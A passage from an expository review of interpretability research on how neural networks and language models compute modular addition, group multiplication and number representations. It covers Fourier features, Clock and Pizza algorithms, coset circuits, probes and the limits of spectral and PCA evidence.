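- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. The responses should be the same in the Pizza, which only uses the sum of the two vectors, and should generally differ in the Clock.
- Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct logits among inputs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all inputs. It is low if the logits depend mainly on a − b.
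- Circle isolation removes all but a few circles from the embedding and measures how many answers remain correct.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network had an accuracy of 32.8%, and it failed completely for particular values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, researchers might have considered 75% a good fit.

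The same network had three more circles in its embedding, each at double the frequency of one of the main three. The midpoint on a doubled circle lies at angle w(a + b), so the network can use it without taking absolute values. This helps most with the nearly opposite pairs on which the main circle fails. The extra circles contributed little by the end of training. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they mattered earlier and that weight decay later made them mostly redundant.

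"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes networks trained with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to change. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, possibly including the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Only two of its heads multiply waves, at frequencies 35 and 52, so the ReLU neurons presumably form the products at the other three frequencies. The remaining heads add a's vector to b's, which is the first step of the Pizza.

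Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### A common template

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract procedure. The paper models this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if c is a number mod 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, then c must be 10. Each remainder narrows c down to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17, and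 only 10 is in both cosets.

A prime such as 113 has no factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues use a looser idea. They assume that a neuron with frequency f receives

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

and adds cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n) to the logit for c, where s and t are constants for that neuron. We can renumber the circle so that f becomes 1, in the same way as reading Z_113 in steps of 8. After renumbering, neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a plain MLP network look much alike. Each is active only on a run of neighbouring numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer to a neighbourhood, and several frequencies together leave one candidate.

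The theory makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, and ρ is the required probability that the correct logit beats all others by more than δ times the number of frequencies, then m frequencies are enough when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice. The networks of Nanda and colleagues have three to five. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of n.

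This makes the contrast between Clock and Pizza less fundamental, but the two still differ in how they respond to a − b and in which inputs they get wrong when they lose a circle. Predicting these errors requires the detailed account. The template is more useful for questions about all these networks, such as how many frequencies to expect.

### Two readings of networks that multiply permutations

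A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations. Here the network receives two permutations of five objects, a and b, from the 120-element group S₅, and has to output their product ab. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a procedure that works for any finite group:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irreducible representation.
2. The MLP layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
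3. The logit for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer, for which abc⁻¹ is the identity, always has the largest trace. For the cyclic group, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), and the procedure becomes Fourier multiplication.

The logits of the S₅ network matched the prediction for two irreps: the four-dimensional standard irrep and the one-dimensional sign irrep, which is +1 for even permutations (those made of an even number of swaps) and −1 for odd ones. Together they explained 84.8% of the logits' variance, and deleting the rest did not increase the loss.

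Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's input from a took only a few distinct values, as did its input from b, and that each input was constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

Suppose such a neuron helps detect whether the product sends object 5 to place 1. The permutation b acts first and moves object 5 to some place k. The product then sends it to place 1 only if a moves the object in place k to place 1. The neuron's input from b is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on k. Its input from a is the negative of the value for the place that a sends to place 1. If the two places match, the inputs cancel. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all signs reversed. Together, the two neurons compute an absolute value that is zero when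 the product sends object 5 to place 1. With one such pair for each of the 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any permutation. Stander and colleagues also found at least two neurons in every network that track whether the product is even or odd.

Much of the evidence for the irrep procedure fits the coset procedure equally well. In the standard irrep, the trace for a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. Chughtai and colleagues' logit for c therefore counts the objects that c and ab send to the same place. Ideal coset detectors, one for each object and place, would produce the same count. The spectra don't distinguish the two procedures either, because any function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is the sum of a constant and a component in the standard irrep.

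McCracken and colleagues describe the coset result as refuting the claim that networks universally use the irrep procedure. It is more convincing as a challenge to step 2. Both accounts have the same irreps in the embedding and can have the same logits, but matrix multiplication does not explain why a neuron's inputs take only five values. Stander and colleagues concluded more broadly that it is very hard to be sure of an interpretation, even in such a small and well-understood setting.

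Geometry helps connect the two readings. The matrices of the standard irrep permute the five corners of a four-dimensional version of the tetrahedron. The permutations that fix one corner form a subgroup, and those that send it to another given corner form a coset of that subgroup. A neuron aligned with a corner therefore detects cosets using entries of the irrep's matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) described their own circuit, the ρ-set circuit, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and turned their explanation into compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. This tests the explanation more strictly than a good fit does, because whatever the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

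### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

None of this explains why training should produce neurons with a single frequency. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that such neurons can solve the task exactly, using a simpler network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Give a neuron the input cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with random phases φ and ψ, and the output weights cos(wc + φ + ψ). The square contains the product

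2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + ψ) = cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

When we multiply the first term on the right by the output weights, the phases cancel in one part of the result, ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), and all the other parts keep a random phase. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows that the parts with random phases average out over many neurons, leaving the cosine, which peaks at the right answer. Gromov reports that ordinary training approximately finds these weights. His network groks even without weight decay, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues needed weight decay or another form of regularisation.

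*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani et al., 2023) gives a reason to expect training to find this solution, which its existence alone doesn't guarantee. The paper studies the networks that, for a given overall size of the weights, have the largest margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) restates the theorem, every maximum-margin network with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons has three properties: each neuron uses a single frequency, its two input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

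For p = 113, that would mean all 56 frequencies, while the clock network uses five. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, and McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trained embedding or another hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies. The theorem also uses an unusual measure of weight size, and it describes only the best solution, not how training might reach it.

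In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how each neuron's frequency emerges during training. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add mod 23. Each neuron ended with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain every frequency, with different sizes and phases. If the initial weights are small, the frequencies grow independently, and the growth speeds up as the weights become larger and the phases line up. A frequency that starts out larger and better aligned than the others soon dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

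The proof covers squared activations, so an experiment tested whether ReLU networks work in a similar way. Replacing ReLU in the trained network with |x|, x² or x⁴, without further training, kept accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of guessing. This is because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. The network therefore relies on the absolute value, as in the Pizza algorithm.

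The network uses the same input weights for a and b, so φ = ψ, and some unwanted terms no longer cancel. They produce false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the correct one when a and b differ, so the correct answer still has the highest output. But we would miss the false peaks if we described this network only by its frequencies, or as a perfect detector of a + b.

### Where the Fourier basis comes from

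He and colleagues begin by writing the weights as sums of waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this presupposes that the Fourier basis is relevant to the task. The objection has little force against the claim that trained networks have sparse spectra, because the clock network's power could have been spread over all 56 frequencies. It is stronger against an account of training, which should include why neurons specialise in waves rather than some other set of patterns.

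Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the pairing of each b with its answer can be written as a p × p matrix with a 1 wherever b meets a + b (mod p) and 0s elsewhere. This matrix shifts every number by a places. It is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above moved one place along, with wrap-around. Shifting by a places is the same as shifting by one place a times, so the eigenvectors of the one-place shift are also eigenvectors of this matrix. Their entries change by the same factor at every step round the circle, as the values of a character do. The eigenvectors are therefore the Fourier waves, and they are the same for every a.

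These matrices enter the equations of training when the weights are small. For one neuron, let u_r, v_r and y_r be the Fourier coefficients at frequency r of its weights for a, for b and for the output. Then

rate of change of u_r ≈ C y_r v̄_r − λu_r

where the bar marks the complex conjugate, C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v_r and y_r are similar, and none of them includes any other frequency. The three coefficients reinforce one another, weight decay shrinks them all, and a frequency that starts too weak dies out.

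To test the derivation on another task, Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. The matrices for XOR share a different set of eigenvectors, the Hadamard basis, whose patterns consist only of +1 and −1. When trained on the numbers 0 to 63, the network developed neurons concentrated on single Hadamard patterns, as the theory predicted. This is good evidence that the relevant basis depends on the task and that researchers can derive it before looking at the weights.

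Wang and colleagues present the equations only as an approximation for the early part of training. In a small test with p = 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those neurons. The derivation also assumes that the activation function is smooth near zero, so ReLU needs separate treatment.

The approach is also limited for permutation groups because their shift matrices do not commute and so have no complete set of shared eigenvectors. A change of basis can at most split the space into blocks, one or more for each irrep. The symmetry of the task does not single out any axes inside a block such as the standard irrep of S₅, so finding the right block does not show whether the neurons inside it multiply matrices or detect cosets.

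## Periodic features of numbers in language models

Language models represent numbers with periodic features, even though the numbers in prices, dates and recipes don't wrap around like those in modular addition, where such features are obviously useful. The likely source is decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers and odd and even numbers alternate.

Because these numbers lie on a line, researchers usually describe a wave by its period T, the number of steps before it repeats. Over N numbers, a wave of frequency k has period N/k. Most studies use only numbers that form a single token, up to 520 in GPT-2 and up to 999 in Llama 3.

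### Filtering waves out of GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They first trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They then applied the DFT to each column of its number embedding table and found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had similar spikes.

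Ten is a multiple of all four periods, so a single pattern that repeats every ten numbers could produce all four spikes as harmonics. The spectrum therefore does not show whether the model has a separate feature for odd and even or only one for the last digit.

The same periods appear in the output of individual layers. Multiplying the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream by the unembedding gives the layer's direct contribution to the logits. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, and the strongest short-period waves from the attention in layer 40 have periods 5 and 10. Most MLP layers also contribute more to the logits of numbers close to 108, a pattern that requires long-period waves. The five largest waves in the final logits add up to a curve that peaks at 108.

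Zhou and colleagues tested which waves matter by filtering them out. Their filter replaces a layer's output with the nearest vector whose logits contain none of the chosen waves. They counted periods up to about 10 as short and the rest as long, and measured accuracy after filtering every attention layer, every MLP layer or both.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
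| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute remainders. This separation is less strict for short waves. Removing them from attention alone lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from both attention and MLP layers lowers it by 73, so the MLP layers must supply much of the same information.

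Some of this damage would occur with any algorithm, since logits that are high at 108 and low at 107 must contain short-period Fourier components. The difference between attention and MLP layers is more informative because a different algorithm might not have produced it.

The spikes come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it had no spikes and reached 94.44% accuracy, with wrong answers often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with frozen pretrained number embeddings and random weights everywhere else. This shows that the embeddings contain something very useful for addition. It doesn't show that the waves are responsible, because pretrained embeddings also differ from random ones in other ways.

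### Reading numbers off circles

A Fourier probe looks for waves along particular directions in activation space. To train one for period T, a researcher records the activation vector h for many inputs whose number n is known, and fits two linear functions:

w_s·h + b_s ≈ sin(2πn/T)

w_c·h + b_c ≈ cos(2πn/T)

The weights minimise the mean squared difference between the two sides. For n = 13 and T = 10, the targets are sin(468°) = 0.951 and cos(468°) = −0.309, which give the point at 108° on a circle. Each increase of 1 in n moves the point by 36°, so 108° represents 3, the remainder when 13 is divided by 10.

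Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B for every whole-number period up to 150. They used activations at the end of prompts such as "8+5=", with the sum as n, and reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in the middle layers. They also used these probes to steer the model's answers about months and weekdays.

A number's position on a circle gives only its remainder when divided by the circle's period, so representing the number takes several circles. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in that work, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5, 7 on the circle of period 10 and 17 on the circle of period 100. The period-100 circle alone separates all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are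 only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 180° on the period-2 circle. Goodfire suggests that the short periods make up for the imprecision of the long ones, but considers this an open question.

Probe results for long periods also need more cautious interpretation. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 100 completes only one cycle, so a probe can partly reproduce it from any smooth measures of size. A wave of period 10 is much harder to reproduce this way because it changes direction twenty times.

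The errors of language models also suggest that they treat digits separately. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when only one digit differed. Its error rate was 6% when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a number line, it should find 121 and 921 far easier to tell apart than 121 and 129.

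They then trained a circular probe for each digit, using sine and cosine targets as above with the digit in place of n. The tens digit changes only every ten numbers, so its targets are stepped versions of the waves with period 100. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases, though base 5 did better. A single circular probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral reads one digit per token, which might encourage it to represent numbers digit by digit, but Llama 3 has a separate token for every number up to 999.

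To test whether Llama 3 uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3. This should add 5 to that digit, modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and came close in about half. An edit based on a linear code for the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but editing them usually failed to produce the exact number intended. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may have already passed some information on before layer 3.

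In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) use a probe that learns its frequencies during training. The probe scores each number from 0 to 999 using weights that must follow sine waves across the numbers, and training also adjusts the phases and amplitudes of these waves. The waves supply weights even for numbers missing from the training data, which an ordinary classifier cannot recognise because it has separate weights for every number.

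Such probes, tested on held-out numbers in ordinary sentences across the layers of six models, were more than 90% accurate in most cases. Most results below 80% came from the first or last layer, where the information about a number is spread over many more features. In a small Llama model, a probe trained on one middle layer worked well on most of the other layers. The format is thus stable through most of the network, perhaps partly because the residual stream carries it forward unchanged.

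Štefánik and colleagues also pushed activations towards the pattern for the correct answer whenever a model was about to make a mistake. At the best layers, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The experiment shows that later layers can use this format, but because the researchers supplied the right answer, it is weaker evidence that imprecise waves caused the errors.

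### A helix against principal components

A language model needs to represent a number's size as well as its periodic features. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, they found that the first principal component of the activations varied almost linearly with the number. They also found spikes in the Fourier spectrum at periods 2, 5 and 10, though the spike at period 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers instead of 360. An alternation between odd and even completes 180.5 cycles over 361 numbers, which is the worst case for spectral leakage.

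They combined the line and the waves in one formula for the residual stream at the token a:

h(a) ≈ C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]ᵀ

Kantamneni and Tegmark model the representation of a number as a linear term plus a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used linear regression to fit a matrix C, which gives each of these nine terms a direction. With a line and a single circle, the points would form a helix, like a spiral staircase, and they also call the version with four circles a helix.

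To test whether the formula captures what the model uses, they ran prompts whose first number was not a, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation for a, or only its first nine principal components. The PCA comparison is demanding because no other nine directions preserve as much variance. The results below are for the best layer of GPT-J.

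| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the full effect and the principal components restore 74%, so the directions with the most variance are not quite the ones that matter most for the sum. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result is not explained by nine terms being flexible enough to fit anything. The helix also worked on numbers left out of the fit. But PCA does better on three of the six tasks, so GPT-J must contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

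Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add with the Clock algorithm. At the last token of GPT-J, a helix in a + b fits the activations well. MLP layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into logits. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities to get from helices for a and b to one for a + b, but they could not isolate that step, and the evidence was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. They make a good case that GPT-J uses the helix, but the existence of the Pizza algorithm is a reason for caution about the claim that the models use the Clock algorithm.

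They also offer a reason for a model to represent numbers with waves rather than a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with R² = 0.997. Adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Spikes where no probe succeeds

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are hard to avoid. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector. It also reports them in a simple count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, with no model involved. People probably write 50 more often than 49 or 51, and a preference for round numbers is enough to create a pattern in the counts that repeats every ten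 numbers.

A number's frequency in text is a poor guide to its last digit, since 43 and 47 may be equally common. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish between embeddings that have spikes in their Fourier spectrum and embeddings from which a linear probe can read n mod T, the remainder when the number n is divided by T. They trained several kinds of network, each with roughly 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. These included a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

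They scored their probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ rescales a probe's accuracy so that chance is 0% and a perfect probe is 100%, whatever the period T. With 1,024 coordinates for only 1,000 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data, so the probes were tested on held-out numbers. At period 10, κ was 85% for the transformer, an accuracy of about 87%, and near zero for the LSTM.

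### Why power does not settle the matter

The mathematical explanation starts by sorting the numbers 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their remainder r, where T divides N. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, μ_r the mean embedding of class r, and μ the mean of all embeddings. Two matrices describe how the embeddings vary:

S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_{n in class r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

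S_B measures the scatter between classes and S_W the scatter within them. The trace of each, written Tr, is the corresponding variance summed over all coordinates. Fu and colleagues divide the DFT by √N, which gives

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

Φ_T = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{T−1} ‖F_{ℓ/T}‖²

where ν is the number of cycles per step. Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics. These waves have the same value at every number in a class, so their coefficients depend only on the class means. Applying Parseval's identity to the T means gives

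Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

and the power at all other frequencies except zero, divided by N, is Tr(S_W). The spectrum therefore gives the exact amount of variance between classes and within them. It doesn't give their directions, because power is a sum over coordinates.

Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, then S_B = 0 and no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any power C and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

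The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single coordinate. For example, when N = 8 and T = 2, each n equals r + 2m, where r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m runs from 0 to 3. Let e(n) = r + Bm for some constant B. The embeddings of the even numbers sum to 6B and those of the odd numbers sum to 6B + 4, so the coefficient at period 2 is −4/√8 and the power is 16/8 = 2 for any B.

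| | B = 0.1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 10, 20, 30 |
| Embeddings of 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1, 11, 21, 31 |
| Power at period 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance between classes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance within classes | 0.0125 | 125 |
| Best accuracy with one threshold | 100% | 62.5% |

At B = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. At B = 10, the two classes alternate along the line, and the best threshold separates 0 from the rest, which classifies five of the eight numbers correctly. In general, a linear classifier for T classes cuts a line into at most T intervals and gives each interval one label. When the classes repeat in a fixed order along the line, each label is correct for one number in every T, with at most one extra correct number at each of the T − 1 boundaries. For N numbers, accuracy is therefore at most 1/T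 + (T − 1)/N, which falls towards chance as N grows.

Fu and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for reading off the remainder. Strictly, the theorem is about power rather than spikes. At B = 10, period 2 has no spike because the neighbouring frequency, 3/8, has a power of about 58.6.

A noisy embedding is a clearer example of how the Fourier spectrum can have a real spike even though a probe can't reliably read the remainder. Suppose e(n) is 0 for the even numbers and 1 for the odd numbers up to 999, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The power at period 2 is typically about 275, compared with an average of 25 elsewhere, but a threshold halfway between the class means is right only about 54% of the time. The Fourier transform averages the noise over a thousand numbers, while a probe has to classify each number from its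 own embedding.

A probe can also read a remainder when no spike is visible. If one coordinate holds the parity exactly and another holds noise with a standard deviation of 100, the noise hides the spike, but a probe can still read the parity from the first coordinate.

The first part of the theorem also needs a qualification, because the proof covers only probes that rely on differences between class means. Suppose the numbers 0 to 7 have the embeddings −3, 3, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1. The even and odd numbers both have a mean embedding of 0, so the power at period 2 is zero, but a probe that labels positive embeddings even and negative ones odd is right for six of the eight numbers. Logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, would not find this rule, because its best fit gives the embedding no weight when the class means are equal. Some power at period T is therefore necessary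 for that probe.

With many coordinates, the useful quantity is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B. Fu and colleagues show that it lies between two limits:

Φ_T / (N(T − 1) λ_max(S_W)) ≤ λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B) ≤ Φ_T / (N λ_min(S_W))

Here λ_max and λ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. If members of the same class vary much more in some directions than in others, the limits are far apart, and the power alone is a poor guide to how well the probe works. At period 10, the LSTM's best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, even though its power was larger. The LSTM's periodic signal lies in directions where numbers with the same last digit differ a lot.

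Fu and colleagues use this result to criticize earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues, which they describe as inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies fully to any claim based on the spectrum alone, but it is only partly fair to these two groups, who also removed frequencies and measured how much performance dropped.

### What makes a remainder readable

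Fu and colleagues changed the training text and retrained the transformer to find out what lets probes read a number's remainders. The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared after every change, but the probes failed after at least some of them.

| Training text | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
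| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other texts | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The random draws in the last row preserve each number's overall frequency but nothing else. Frequency is therefore enough to produce spikes, while readable remainders depend on which words and other numbers appear near a number. The model from that row also learned addition of six- and nine-digit numbers more slowly than the original. This is only weak evidence that the remainders help with addition, because the model had never seen a number in a meaningful context.

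κ also depends on the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights in training). With an optimiser called Muon, κ at period 10 was 85.4% for the transformer and, for two modern recurrent designs, 77.8% (Gated DeltaNet) and 76.7% (Mamba-2). With the more common AdamW, the figures were 72.1%, 69.7% and 80.1%. The LSTM used AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72.1%, which is still far above the LSTM's chance-level κ. Adding residual connections like the transformer's raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 39% at period 10 and 85% at period 2. Word vectors that Fu and colleagues made from the same text with two classical methods scored 27% and 29% at period 10.

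The original transformer's κ was lower at period 5 (63.5%) than at period 10 (85.4%), although a number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5. A linear probe can't always recover the remainder from a representation of the last digit. On a circle of period 10, the digits 3 and 8 lie opposite each other, but a linear probe for period 5 has to put them in the same class.

Eight published models, from GPT-2 (124 million weights) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), did better, and all had κ above 98% at periods 2, 5 and 10. On remainders after division by 7, seven of them scored at or near chance, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 84%.

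### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, so the frequencies and contexts of ordinary text could not affect the results. The results depended on how numbers were split into tokens. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the spectra had sharp spikes and the probes were nearly perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. With sums below 1,000, where every number is one token, the spectra varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found no spikes in a GPT-2-XL they trained from random weights on single-token sums.

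Long numbers force the model to work with remainders. If a and b are three-digit blocks in the same position, the matching block of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Producing each output token requires addition modulo 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. These models use the same table for input embeddings and output weights, so learning to produce the right output also shapes the embeddings. When every sum fits in one token, sums do not wrap around, and the model can succeed or fail in several ways. With AdamW, one of two runs learned to generalise and the other never did.

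The periods changed with the number base. In models that added six-digit numbers in base 10, probes perfectly recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the Fourier spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which addition mod 10 splits into separate problems mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into problems mod 3 and mod 5, while addition mod 16 doesn't split this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add mod 113 with waves even though 113 is prime and doesn't split either.

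## Principal component analysis of activations

Most inputs to a language model, such as questions or news stories, have no natural order, so researchers can't use the Fourier transform to study them, but they can still use principal component analysis. However, the directions in which activations vary most may not be the ones that matter for the network's computation, and researchers' choices before the calculation can change which directions rank highest.

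### The procedure

1. Choose n inputs and a place in the network, and record the n × d activation matrix X.
2. Subtract each column's mean to get the centred matrix X_c.
3. Use the SVD to write X_c as U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, with the largest variance first.
4. Compute the explained variance of each component, s_i² / Σ_j s_j², where s_i is its singular value.
5. Keep the first k components, V_k, and project the activations onto them. The product X_c V_k gives k scores for each input, and if k is 2 or 3 the researcher can plot them.

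Multiplying the scores by V_kᵀ and adding the means back gives an approximation of the original activations, and no other k directions give a smaller squared error. A component that "explains" 40% of the variance accounts for 40% of the spread among the activations, but its share in producing the output may be larger or smaller. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two runs on the same data can give mirror-image plots.

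### A circle in the last tenth of the variance

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, with these activations on the inputs n = 0 to 7:

(3(−1)ⁿ, cos(2πn/8), sin(2πn/8))

The first coordinate is 3 for even numbers and −3 for odd ones. The other two place the eight inputs around a circle. All three coordinates have a mean of 0, their variances are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, and their covariances are zero. The first principal component is therefore the odd–even coordinate, with 90% of the variance, and the two circle coordinates have 5% each.

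A plot of components 1 and 2 shows two columns of points, one for the even numbers and one for the odd. The circle lies in the plane of components 2 and 3, so this plot shows it edge-on. Researchers often choose k as the smallest number of components that reaches a set share of the variance. Here the first component holds 90% of the variance, so a 90% threshold keeps only that component, which removes the circle and reduces the eight inputs to two points. A 95% threshold also keeps component 2, which preserves only one diameter of the circle. Yet the circle alone distinguishes all eight inputs, including odd from even.

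Small changes in preparation give very different results from the same layer:

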